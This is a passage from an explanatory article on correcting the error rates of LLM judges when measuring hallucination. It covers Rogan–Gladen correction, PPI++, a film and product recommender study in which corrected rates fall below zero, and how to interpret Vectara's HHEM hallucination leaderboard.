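| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The uncorrected verdicts favoured the wrong model, and correcting them with shared error rates made this worse. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from Gemma's wrong ones. Only PPI++ gave a clear difference in the right direction, but it overstated the size of that difference, and its interval missed the true value.

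Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with intervals. A large difference is a reason not to share error rates between the models, but sharing them can mislead even when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the correction with shared rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were almost exactly equal.

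### When corrected rates fall below zero

Error rates can differ just as much between datasets. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) asked four language models to recommend films, toys and local businesses, and counted a recommendation as hallucinated if the relevant catalogue did not contain it. A judge model compared each title with eight likely catalogue entries, because an item can have several names. Ravikumar also labelled 201 recommendations by hand.

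The table shows the judge's errors on those 201 items and the hallucination rates it gave the four models. The error counts are calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Catalogue | Real items wrongly flagged | Missing items caught | Uncorrected hallucination rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 1 of 40 | 3 of 3 | 0.6% to 2.7% |
| Yelp (businesses) | 6 of 52 | 28 of 28 | 11.6% to 38.7% |
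| Amazon (toys) | 9 of 37 | 33 of 41 | 49.3% to 61.0% |

After the Rogan–Gladen correction, the Amazon rates became 44.4% to 65.4%, but three of the four MovieLens rates fell below zero. This is probably because the correction subtracts the judge's false-flag rate from each model's flag rate. The judge wrongly flagged 1 of the 40 real films, or 2.5%, and those three models had flag rates of only 0.6%, 1.2% and 2.0%. Ravikumar instead attributes the negative rates to having only three labelled films that were missing from the catalogue.

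One error in 40 is compatible with a true false-flag rate from about 0.1% to 13%, so the sample was far too small to correct rates of 1% or 2%. Using error rates from another catalogue would have been worse, because the Amazon figures would turn a MovieLens rate of 2.0% into −40%. Ravikumar sensibly kept the uncorrected rates as the main results.

The study also shows that a judge can be poor on individual items and still give nearly the right overall rate. On Amazon, it misjudged 17 of the 78 labelled items, with 9 false flags and 8 misses. These errors almost cancelled out, so its overall rate was only about one percentage point too high. The cancellation does not make any single flag more reliable.

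### Reading a hallucination leaderboard

Published hallucination rates are often uncorrected flag rates. The software company Vectara asks each model on its hallucination leaderboard to summarise a private set of articles, then scores every summary with its own detector, HHEM. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a summary scoring below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. According to DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, the set has more than 7,700 articles, the detector is version 2.3 and the last update was in May 2026. AI CERTs reports a lowest rate of 3.3% on the day of release, for a version of the set dated 19 November 2025.

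With 7,700 summaries, chance in which articles were selected would move a rate of 3.3% by only about 0.4 points either way. The detector's errors can move it far more. The table shows what 3.3% would mean under assumed error rates, not ones measured for HHEM.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 6.6% |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 4.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.7% |
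| 0.80 | 0.96 | −0.9% |

The bottom row cannot describe this model's summaries. If HHEM flags hallucinated summaries more often than sound ones, a flag rate of 3.3% means it wrongly flags at most about 3.3% of the model's sound summaries. That limit is useful, but it doesn't show how many hallucinations HHEM misses.

Small gaps between models need the same caution. Suppose the leaderboard lists one model at 3.3% and another at 5.3%, and the detector catches 80% of hallucinations from both. If it wrongly flags 3% of the first model's sound summaries and 5% of the second's, perhaps because the second paraphrases more, both models have a true hallucination rate of about 0.4%. A longer summary also has more chances to contain an error, so it helps that the leaderboard also lists summary length.

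*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a paper by current and former Vectara researchers, introduces another method, FaithJudge. It gives a judge examples of hallucinations that people have marked in other models' responses to the same article. The paper reports that FaithJudge agrees with human judgements notably better than existing automated methods do, and uses it for a second leaderboard. A model's rates on the two leaderboards are not interchangeable, because each judge makes its own errors.

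The leaderboard is a reasonable way to choose a few models to try. To estimate how often one of them will hallucinate in practice, a company should run the model on the company's own documents and have people label a random sample of the output. If it also wants to use a judge's flags, it should use PPI++ to combine them with the human labels. The company needs a separate labelled sample for each model it compares.
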